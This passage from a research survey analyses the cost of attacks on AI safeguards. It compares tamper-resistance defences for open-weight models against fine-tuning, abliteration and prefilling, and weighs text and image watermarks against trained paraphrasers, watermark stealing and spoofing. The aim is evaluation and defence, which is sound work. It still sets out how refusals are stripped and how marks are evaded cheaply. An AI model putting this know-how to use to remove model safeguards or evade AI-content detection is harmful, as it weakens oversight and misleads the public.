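A step is also a poor unit for comparing papers, because the number of examples per step varies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) collected the largest settings that earlier papers had used. The last column below is the product of the first two, and it is an upper limit because a paper may not have used its largest settings together.

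| Paper | Most steps | Most examples per step | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 4 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

The 500-step attacks on TAR may thus have used about 20 times as many examples as the 3,000-step attacks on unlearned models. Examples also differ in length, so tokens are a better unit than steps or examples.

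### Small changes to the same attack

Qi and colleagues tested TAR's early claim with 1,000-step attacks that stayed within its budget, changing only details of the attack. They also tested RepNoise, a 2024 method by Domenic Rosati and colleagues that pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. According to the RepNoise paper, a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

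| Change to the original test | Effect on RepNoise | Effect on TAR (WMDP biology score) |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs with different random seeds | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model | Best run above 60% for all three attacks tested |
| A widely used training program instead of the designers' own | As harmful as the undefended model, and more consistently | Attacks generally succeeded more consistently |
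| A gentler learning-rate schedule | Not tested | Attack succeeded consistently |
| Questions in the model's usual chat format, with no training at all | Not tested | First released model rose from about 25% to above 45% |

Varying the random seed was the most informative change. RepNoise's original test code presented the training examples in the same order every time, so repeating the attack would have given the same result. The original TAR paper reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. Those results were within the range that Qi and colleagues saw over five runs, but that range also included scores close to the undefended model's. Five runs of 1,000 steps total 5,000 steps, so an attacker could run the attack five times and keep the best result without exceeding the budget in TAR's early claim.

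The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. TAR had made the first few steps of some attacks so large that they damaged the model, and starting with smaller steps mostly avoided this. This weakness resembles the one that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to remove by changing *L*. After the change, their simulated attacks no longer recovered from a bad start, but a real attack with a different learning-rate schedule could avoid the bad start.

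Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that one attack largely broke TAR. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small set of added parameters. Qi and colleagues point out that the TAR paper's security claims did not emphasise this result, although an attacker would choose the method that works.

TAR also damaged the model in ways the original tests had missed. After the first release did badly with the chat format, TAR's designers independently released a second model that fixed a data problem. The second model's score no longer rose when the format changed, but it often gave nonsense answers to ordinary biology questions, such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama model. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell much less, from 65.7% to 55.0%, so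 reporting only MMLU would have hidden most of the damage.

Because of results like these, Qi and colleagues advise designers to state a narrow threat model. They consider a safeguard useful even if it survives only a customer's harmless fine-tuning, as long as its designers don't present it as protection against a determined attacker.

### Longer attacks

Even if the seed, schedule and training program were fixed, an attacker could still train for longer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) survey fifteen defences in *A Few Steps Further* and argue that all of them are vulnerable to this. Some defences aim to stop harmful training from working, while others let it work but try to make the model useless. Both kinds are designed to resist a limited attack, which may be a small shift in the parameters or activations, or a short simulated attack, as in TAR. Nothing enforces the protection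 after release, so an attacker who keeps training may eventually move the model beyond the conditions the defence was built for.

To test this, they applied six of the defences to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs. Each run went through 9,000 harmful questions and answers three times, which took 3,375 steps of eight examples. At no more than 512 tokens per example, this is at most 14 million tokens, or about 6.6 × 10^17 operations for an 8-billion-parameter model. A GPU that does 10^14 operations per second would need under two hours. Even the "long" attack would therefore cost less than $6 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour.

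The model was more harmful at the end than at release in all 72 runs. An automated judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how useful the answers would be to someone with a harmful aim, and the average rise was 0.372. The defences made practically no difference on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

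"All 72" sounds stronger than it is, because the smallest rise was only 0.022 and each run used a single random seed. In some runs the attacker also paid for the harmful answers with a loss of general ability, as these results at the highest learning rate show:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 and 0.537 |
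| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 and 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 and 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 and 0.378 |

VAA trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its parameters, with extra weight on the safety examples it handles worst. On Zephyr, it withstood the attack at every learning rate, but the defended model had already lost much of its ability before the attack, compared with the undefended Zephyr, which scored 0.664. On Qwen3, the attack produced a somewhat harmful model that did little better than guessing on the ability tests, which is arguably a success for the defence.

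The results support the argument about length less directly than the paper's title suggests. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences failed early rather than late. VAA's result on Zephyr also doesn't show that VAA would pass the doubling check, because the learning rate fell towards zero by the end of each run. The last thousand steps therefore changed the model far less than a thousand steps in the middle of a longer attack would.

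### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

An attacker can also avoid the step limit by not fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two well-known methods of this kind in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Abliteration finds a direction in the model's activations linked to refusing and edits the parameters to remove it. Prefilling supplies the first few words of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

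They trained their own versions of TAR and of SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. The table shows their main results on Llama 3.1 8B as the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Benchmark | SEAM, no attack | SEAM, abliteration | TAR, no attack | TAR, abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
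| HarmBench | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

Prefilling alone had a much smaller effect on these models. Kuo and colleagues summarise their results as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The 16% figure comes from a smaller TAR model. TAR on HarmBench is an exception to this summary because it failed on 29% of requests even without an attack.

The evidence against SEAM is much clearer than that against TAR. Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as broken if any version answered it, but they did not give the unedited model 96 tries. A single randomly chosen edit of TAR succeeded on 5% of BeaverTails requests, the same rate as with no attack. For SEAM, one edit chosen in advance succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, so extra tries explain little of the rise. The paper's figures for TAR also vary, since another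 table gives 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench for the same full search, and a separate experiment gives 83% on BeaverTails.

This version of TAR protects refusals instead of removing knowledge, a use for which its designers had reported only marginal success. Abliteration would probably work less well against unlearning, because a model that has truly lost the knowledge can't supply it even if it stops refusing.

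Abliteration takes hardly any compute. Kuo and colleagues found the directions by running 256 prompts through the model. If those prompts averaged 50 tokens, that would take about 2 × 10^14 operations, or two seconds on the same GPU. Testing the edited versions takes longer because each has to write answers. A claim that a safeguard withstands 5,000 or even 50,000 training steps doesn't cover abliteration, because it involves no training.

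Kuo and colleagues then added simulated abliteration to the training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, this reduced the success rate of abliteration on Llama 3.1 8B from 99% for the undefended model to 67%, and the success rate of fine-tuning from 76.6% to 43.0%. An attacker who chose abliteration would still succeed on most requests.

### Letting the attacker search

Testing several kinds of attack, and tuning each to the model, comes closer to what an attacker would do. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) standardizes this kind of testing. For each pairing of a model and an attack, a program tries 40 settings and keeps the one that makes the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test, by more than a tenth. Without that limit, attacks sometimes produced models that complied with everything but had lost most of their ability.

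They ran nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had published defences. Every model's harmfulness rose above 0.74 under at least one attack, on the same scale from 0 to 1. Larger models did not seem more resistant. In a smaller test, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

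TAR reduced the worst result by 0.12 compared with the same Llama model without a defence, but it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack from about 45% to 18%. About 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Several defence designers had assumed weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences against an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. One of them, Booster, reduced the harmfulness of a Qwen3 model under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version of both defences ended with a harmfulness of 0.82 or higher. A paper could truthfully report that Booster protected Qwen3 against the weak attack, which resembles a company fine-tuning on data that contains a few bad examples. Qi and colleagues recommend narrow claims of this kind.

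The step count of a successful attack leaves out the resources used to search for its settings. An attacker who tries 40 settings for 1,000 steps each uses 40,000 steps, but someone who copies the winning settings needs only 1,000. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best methods had withstood only several hundred when outsiders attacked them.

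### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues got the strongest positive result by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They made a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every training document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. A more selective filter passed such documents to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove them. Even the most thorough use of that classifier added less than 1% to the training compute.

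*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data, then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The attack trained them on two passes through the WMDP team's collection of 24,453 hazardous papers, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack far better than models with safeguards added after training. They also kept their general abilities, and training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back.

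By the formula of six operations per parameter per token, the attack took

6 × 6.86 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations.

The GPU that does 10^14 operations per second would need about 35 hours. The actual attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 GPU-hours. The table compares the attacks with the original training, again assuming $3 per GPU-hour.

| | Attack | Original training | Attack as a share of training |
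|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.055% |
| Operations, by the formula | 1.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 0.055% |
| GPU-hours | 34 | 15,632 | 0.22% |
| Assumed rental cost | About $100 | About $47,000 | 0.22% |

The shares differ because the attack used its processors less efficiently. O'Brien and colleagues give a somewhat higher count of operations for the original training, 3.1 × 10^22, mainly because their program repeated some calculations to save memory. By that count, the attack's share would be about 0.04% if the attack did not repeat calculations in the same way.

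The longest attack in this literature therefore costs about $100 in compute. O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is "not a very large amount" and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. An attack 100 times as long would use about 5.5% as many tokens as the original training and cost about $10,000. That is still well below the cost of training a similar model, which is the upper limit in TAR's threat model. These tests don't show whether the filtered models would withstand such an attack.

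O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training data may be harder to get than compute and could cost tens of thousands of dollars to collect. They base this on the cost of making WMDP, but part of that money paid for writing exam questions, and the papers they trained on came from a public index. In any case, "10,000 steps" measures compute, the resource an attacker can most easily get more of.

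The test scores also had limited room to rise under attack. Many WMDP questions are easy to guess, and someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46% in biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%, so fully restoring the missing knowledge would have raised the score by less than eight points. On a second test, which hid the options, the gap was about 12 points and the filtered model scored no better than chance. Both models were weak for their size because O'Brien and colleagues had limited funds for training.

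An attacker who wants biology knowledge can also use other models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which anyone can download for free, scored 64.6% on the same 868 questions. Filtering one model therefore adds little to the compute, data and expertise an attacker needs to get that knowledge, unless the model is better than the unfiltered ones already available.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's activations on harmful text, mostly prevented this, but no combination of the defenses worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it such a passage. An attacker who already has the passage may not need the model, although the model could still help explain it. Filtering also seems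 to work only for precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked small models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that the filtering helped little, probably because a model needs no special facts to comply with a harmful request.

### Assuming that the safeguard will fail

A developer can assume that a capable attacker will succeed in tampering with a model and measure how dangerous the result is, without estimating the compute, data and expertise the attacker would need. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

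OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, the ability to collect specialised data, and a compute budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. At $3 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys about 330,000 GPU-hours, nearly 10,000 times what the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used. The researchers acted as the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's training methods, which few outsiders could match.

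The researchers easily reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero by training it further with rewards for compliance, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to search the web and answer hard biology questions, including some that required finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They separately trained it on hacking exercises.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model did slightly better than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one test and worse on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level for biology, at which a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open model R1 with web search. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little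 to the risk from existing open models. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

This approach avoids most of the problems that Qi and colleagues found, because the result doesn't depend on a safeguard surviving. The developer has no reason to prefer a weak attack unless it wants the model to look safe, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in the release, and few outsiders have the resources to repeat the work. The comparison with other open models probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added, since the researchers did not give those models the same extra training. The measured harm is a minimum, because better training methods or tools could later make the same downloaded model more harmful.

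The study also gives a less encouraging result for data filtering. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. It did not make that reduction for o4-mini. After both models were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Halving some of the data is much milder than removing every document with two suspicious terms, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. But it does mean that "we filtered the training data" is too vague to count as a safety claim unless the developer also reports how much it removed and what the model still knows.

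## Watermarks and what the attacker knows

An attacker needs a copy of a model to tamper with it, but only the marked text or image to remove a watermark. Most attacks on watermarks also take little compute. A threat model for a watermark therefore mainly has to state what the attacker knows about the mark and how much damage to the content they will accept.

### How a word-list watermark works

A language model writes by giving each token in its vocabulary a probability and drawing one at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to bias the draw. Before each token, a program uses a secret rule and the previous token to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It makes every green token more likely, typically by multiplying its weight by about 7.4. If only one token makes sense, the model still nearly always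 picks it, so the writing suffers little. Readers don't notice a pattern because the lists change with every token.

The detector needs the secret rule but not the model. It recreates the lists, counts the green tokens *g* in a text of *T* tokens, and calculates

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

where *γ* is the green share of the vocabulary. The score *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what an unmarked text would have on average.

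If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A student's own essay with 107 green tokens has a *z* of 1.0, which is unremarkable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found an average of 159.5 green tokens in marked texts of this length, which gives a *z* of 8.4. They count a text as marked if *z* is above 4, or about 128 green tokens. At that threshold, the test wrongly flags about three unmarked texts in 100,000. It caught 98.4% of the marked ones, and most of those it missed were passages where the model had little choice of words, such as text it had memorised.

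By the same numbers, keeping the lists secret more than triples the edits an attacker needs. Each edit affects two tokens, the one changed and the next one, whose lists depend on it. An attacker who knew the lists could turn both red, so about 16 well-chosen edits would bring the average marked text down to the threshold. Without the lists, each of the two tokens turns green or red at random, and the attacker would need about 53 edits. Longer texts take more edits. In a stricter version of the watermark that never uses red tokens, changing 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way still leaves a *z* of 6.3.

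### What helps an attacker remove or forge a mark

Removal and spoofing harm different people. A spammer who removes the mark can pass off machine-written text as human, while someone who spoofs it can make a company appear to have generated a racist article. An attacker with the key can do either at will, so nearly every scheme assumes the key stays secret.

Access to the detector is the next most useful, because the attacker can keep editing until the watermark is no longer detected, or check a forgery before publishing it. An attacker can also learn from samples of marked text which words the watermark favours. A second, unmarked model can paraphrase the text, but the attack is only worthwhile if that model is weaker than the marked one. An attacker who is satisfied with an unmarked open-weight model's output can use that model instead and has no watermark to remove.

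The attacker also chooses how much text quality to give up. Anyone can remove a watermark by replacing the text with gibberish, so a removal rate means little unless the resulting text must meet a minimum standard of quality.

Some design choices make one attack harder and the other easier. If the lists depend on the previous three tokens instead of one, an attacker has many more lists to learn, so spoofing is harder. But each edit then changes the lists for more of the following tokens, so removal is easier.

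### The attackers that designers assume

*SynthID-Image* (2025), on Google's watermark for pictures, has one of the more explicit threat models. It considers both removal and forgery, and separates everyday editing from deliberate attack. The mark has to survive everyday editing on average over 30 kinds of change, such as cropping, compression and photo filters. Robustness to deliberate attack depends on the worst change an attacker could find, and how to train for that remains largely unsolved. Google therefore enforced this kind of robustness only against attackers with limited information and compute, and the paper describes the aim as making attacks as difficult as possible. That is close to a claim about the resources an attack needs, but the paper gives no number for "constrained compute".

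The table compares it with other well-known schemes. Unigram is a version of the green-list watermark that uses the same list throughout.

| Scheme | Content | What the attacker has | What the mark should withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Text | Full knowledge of the lists, in the worst-case calculation | Edits to somewhat under a quarter of a long text |
| Unigram | Text | No key | A limited number of edits |
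| Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme | Text | No key, but free choice of prompts and any feasible computation | Attempts to tell marked text from unmarked |
| Stable Signature | Images | Ordinary editing tools | Changes of fixed strength, without several kinds of noise |
| Gaussian Shading | Images | Ordinary editing tools | Changes of fixed strength, without rotations or flips |
| SynthID-Image | Images | Limited information and compute | 30 everyday changes, removal and forgery |

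*SynthID-Image* reports the gaps in the tests of Stable Signature and Gaussian Shading. The paper describes a competing product, but anyone can rotate a picture on a phone. In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024) argue more broadly that the designers of four leading text watermarks, including the green list, tested robustness only against attackers who didn't know how the mark worked. This is a little unfair to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, whose worst-case calculation assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the mark, but that calculation covers only edits to single tokens, not a rewrite of the whole text.

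### Attacks on text watermarks

In early 2024, the leading green-list scheme was a variant whose lists depend on several tokens, and researchers thought it was safe from spoofing. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, spoofed and removed the watermark, with an average success rate of over 80% for each. They knew the design but not the key, had no access to the detector, and spent less than $50 on queries at January 2024 ChatGPT prices. On long texts, an ordinary paraphrasing program almost never removed the watermark, and none of the other attacks they compared reached a 25% success rate.

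The $50 is a development cost. It buys an approximate copy of the lists, which the attacker can reuse with their own model, without further queries. The cost comes to 5 cents per article if the attacker forges 1,000 articles. A provider could raise the price by changing its key often, since each new key would force the attacker to collect new samples.

Changing keys does not protect against the attack by Diaa and colleagues, which uses no samples of the provider's marked text. They knew the watermarking methods, so they could generate their own keys and train a small open model to paraphrase text in a way that defeats the method whatever the key. Training took under seven hours on one GPU and cost at most $10. The paraphraser had no more than 7 billion parameters, but when it rewrote text from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it evaded detection over 96% of the time on each of the four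 main schemes. It also worked well on watermarks it had not trained on, so an attacker who has downloaded the finished paraphraser doesn't need to know which watermark they face.

Later attacks removed watermarks at higher rates. Hwang, Park and Ok (2025), in *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion*, report over 99% evasion on a range of schemes without querying the marked model. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) used 10,000 marked texts to build its attack. In eight of its test settings, a detector tuned to flag 1% of unmarked texts caught at most 3% of the marked ones after the attack.

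Instead of a green list, Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, uses a keyed function to score candidate tokens and picks the next token through a series of pairwise contests. *Vaporizer* (2026) tested several ready-made attacks on it, and the best, a standard paraphraser, removed the mark from only 14% of samples. None of those attacks had been tuned to SynthID-Text, so the 14% is weak evidence of how it would hold up against a determined attacker. The same was true of the "almost 0%" figure for the green-list variant before Jovanović and colleagues attacked it. SynthID-Text can also be spoofed, as *DITTO* (2025) showed by training a model to imitate the marked one.

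### How much quality the attacker gives up

Some of these success rates fall sharply when the text must also be of good quality. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared published attacks under common rules. The best spoofing attack fooled the detector 98–100% of the time, but its success rate fell to 47–64% when the text also had to pass an automated quality check. That attack needs the marked model's word probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Among removal attacks, one that rewrites only suspicious passages removed the most marks from news-style web text, but asking a language model to rewrite the whole text did better when quality also counted.

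A test in *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) shows an even larger effect. A user adds this watermark by instructing the model, for instance to catch people who paste a document into a chatbot. The attacker trained on 100 watermarked samples.

| Required score for keeping the content | Trained attack | Plain paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest requirement | 98.6% | 39.2% |
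| At least 4 | 37.8% | 39.2% |
| At least 4.5 | 7.3% | 38.7% |

These are evasion rates for one of three kinds of mark. The trained attack succeeded mostly by losing content, which might suit a spammer but not a student who needs every argument in the essay. Someone who reported only the top row would conclude that training gives the attacker a huge advantage, while the bottom row alone would lead to the opposite conclusion.

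### Attacks on image watermarks

*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) erases an image's watermark by adding another on top. Both watermarks rely on changes too small to see, and the new changes disturb the old ones. The attacker needs only a program that adds watermarks. To choose the most damaging watermark, the attacker must also know which scheme the image already carries, but a classifier could identify it with 87.8% to 95.3% accuracy. Keeping the scheme's name secret would therefore provide very little protection.

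*MarkNull* (2026) attacked SynthID-Image as Google deploys it and reports a "catastrophic failure" under the more advanced attacks, although the mark resisted a simpler one. The test used only 20 images, so even if an attack succeeded on all of them, its true success rate could be as low as about 86%. The result is still evidence against relying on the mark to stop a capable attacker, since nobody outside Google had the detector's code. The researchers checked for the mark by asking Google's Gemini chatbot, as anyone can.

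### A proof that nobody can see the mark

Watermark designers can prove some properties the way cryptographers do. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proved in *Undetectable watermarks for language models* (2024) that a watermark can be invisible to anyone without the key, even someone who can send the model any prompts they like.

The scheme treats each token as a string of bits. If the model gives the next bit a 70% chance of being 1, an ordinary program would draw a random number between 0 and 1 and write a 1 if the number is below 0.7. The watermark instead takes the number from a keyed function whose output looks random. The detector, which has the key, recalculates the numbers and checks whether the bits follow them more closely than they would by chance. To avoid using the same numbers twice, the scheme begins each text with truly random choices and feeds them into the function.

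A program that could distinguish marked text from unmarked text could also distinguish the pseudorandom function's output from true randomness. Such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography rests on the assumption that one-way functions exist. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) states the same kind of guarantee for its scheme, against every attacker whose running time is polynomial in the key length. With a specific function and key length, a designer could turn this guarantee into a security level in bits, as for a cipher.

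The security level depends on which problem is assumed to be hard. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) bases an undetectable watermark on a different problem, in which the attacker has to use noisy clues to find a secret string of *n* bits. Only log *n* of the bits are 1. If *n* is 1,024 and the logarithm is base 2, ten bits are 1 and there are about 2^78 possible secrets. The security level is then at most about 78 bits, which is less than NIST accepts for encryption, so a designer would need a larger *n*.

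Undetectability guarantees that the watermark doesn't noticeably reduce quality. It also blocks attacks that learn favoured words from samples, because any visible preference would make the watermark detectable. But it doesn't stop an attacker from removing the mark. Diaa and colleagues' $10 paraphraser evaded four schemes over 96% of the time, including Christ, Gunn and Zamir's. This doesn't contradict the undetectability theorem, because the paraphraser didn't need to detect the mark to remove it.

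### A proof that the mark can be removed

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that no watermark can resist every attacker, under certain assumptions. They call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without clearly reducing quality. Their attacker doesn't know the key or even the scheme, but can do two things:

- judge whether a candidate answer to the prompt is at least as good as the marked one;
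- make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality.

The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality doesn't drop, and repeats. This is a random walk through the set of good answers. The proof also assumes that the walk "mixes", meaning that after enough steps its position no longer depends on where it started. The resulting text is then independent of the key, so the detector is no more likely to flag it than any unmarked text. The new text doesn't have to keep the original meaning, so an essay with a different argument is acceptable if it would get the same grade.

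If mixing takes *t* steps and each change preserves quality with probability *ε*, the attack needs a number of changes proportional to *t*/*ε*. If *t* is 1,000 and *ε* is one half, that is on the order of 2,000 changes. But the theorem doesn't give a value of *t* for real text, so it proves that removal is possible without showing how many changes it takes.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks. It lowered the green-list scheme's average *z*-score from 6.2 to 1.6, which is too low to be caught even by a detector that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. GPT-4 rated the originals only slightly higher than the attacked texts. The researchers also removed the watermarks that two other schemes put on images.

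In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions directly, and neither held up well. They ran walks of up to 1,000 steps and asked a language model which of two starting texts each result came from. The model was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the rest, so the walks had not mixed. The best automated judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgements. The walks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% if people also had to agree that the text had kept its quality.

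The two groups disagree partly because Zhang and colleagues' quality scores cover only successful attacks, while the 26% and 10% include failures too. Slow mixing also matters less than it seems, because a text can lose its watermark long before it loses every trace of its origin. The most successful attacks paraphrase the text, and a paraphrased essay is usually easy to match to the original. Harel-Canada and colleagues show that the random walk is a poor attack, but their conclusion that watermarks are much more robust than the theory suggests doesn't extend to trained paraphrasers.

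The finding about quality in *Sandcastles in the Storm* is harder to dismiss. Diaa and colleagues measured quality automatically, so human reviewers might reject some of their successful attacks too. But Zhang and colleagues expected judging quality to get easier as models improve, and the judges in *Sandcastles in the Storm* date from 2024 and early 2025.

Zhang and colleagues still see a use for "weak" watermarks, which survive only a specified set of changes, because they can make cheating or misinformation more expensive or inconvenient. The added expense depends on what an attack costs, and the published costs for text are $50 or less.

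### What EU rules ask for

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). The marking must be as robust as is technically feasible, given the cost and the state of the art. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) define robustness as covering "both common alterations and adversarial attacks".

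The details are in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that don't sign it must show that their own approach is adequate, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the part on marking, according to the European Commission (2026).

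Signatories generally have to add a digitally signed metadata label and an invisible watermark to images, sound and video. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. At about that length, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector missed 1.6% of unedited watermarked texts.

Under the Code, marks should survive ordinary processing, including compression, cropping, screenshots, translation and paraphrasing. Signatories also have to assess resistance to malicious copying, removal, regeneration and modification. But they choose which malicious behaviour is plausible for their product, and the Code sets no attacker budget and makes testing by independent experts optional. One company could test its text watermark with a ready-made paraphraser and another with a paraphraser trained for seven hours. Both could report testing against removal,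 although their results might be as far apart as 14% and 96%.

The Code also changes attackers' access to detectors. Signatories must provide a free detector, and must open it to the general public if the public may see the content. A threat model that assumes a private detector is therefore out of date for most images. For plain text, signatories may restrict the detector to verified users such as regulators, journalists and researchers. The Code also encourages rate limits, which would restrict how often an attacker can test content on the detector, but it lets each company set the limit.

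## What a measured attack cost shows and how long it holds

A successful attack sets an upper bound on the attack cost, but a failed one sets no lower bound unless something else rules out better attacks. For example, the watermark paraphraser cost $10 to train, so anyone with the same skill, knowledge and access can remove the watermark for at most $10. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) likewise describes attack-based tests of image classifiers as giving an "upper-bound on robustness".

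Even the upper bound applies only to attackers with expertise similar to that of the one who succeeded. The $10 paid for computing time, and the researchers who spent it already knew how to train such a paraphraser. A novice would need more than $10 until someone publishes the trained paraphraser.

### The rule of three

Failed attacks can support a minimum cost if real attackers search the same way as the tester. Suppose a tester makes *n* independent tries, each with probability *p* of success, and all of them fail. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

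(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is at most about 3/*n*. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask first how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects.

The rule also gives a minimum average cost for a successful attack. An attacker who pays *c* per try spends *c*/*p* on average for one success. Since *p* is at most 3/*n*, the average is at least *cn*/3, which is a third of what the tester spent. If 1,000 tries at $10 each all fail, *p* is at most 0.3% and a success costs at least $3,333 on average. FAR.AI's $14,200 minimum relies on the same rule. A developer who wanted to claim a minimum of $1 million would have to spend $3 million on failed attacks.

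The floor is an average, so some attackers will pay less. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker with only $1,000, enough for 100 tries, has a 26% chance of at least one success.

The floor also drops quickly if the test doesn't match the assumptions:

| Difference from the assumptions | Highest plausible success rate | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | $3,333 |
| The tester's judge overlooks a quarter of successes | 0.4% | $2,500 |
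| The attacker's tries succeed 26 times as often as the tester's | 7.8% | $128 |
| The 1,000 tries are 100 versions each of ten ideas | 26% | $39 |
| The attacker uses a method the tester never tried | No limit | None |

The factor of 26 is the advantage that FAR.AI's expert had over random search on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the fourth row, all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, so the tester has in effect made only ten tries, and an attacker needs to try only one version of each idea. The last row is the most serious problem because skilled attackers invent new methods.

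### What cryptographers have instead

Cryptographers couldn't use the rule of three even if attackers never changed their methods. To support a floor of 2^128 steps, they would have to run about 3 × 2^128 steps of failed attacks. They rely instead on reductions to well-studied problems, years of open attack, and safety margins. AI safeguards have much less of each:

| Support | Cryptography | AI safeguards |
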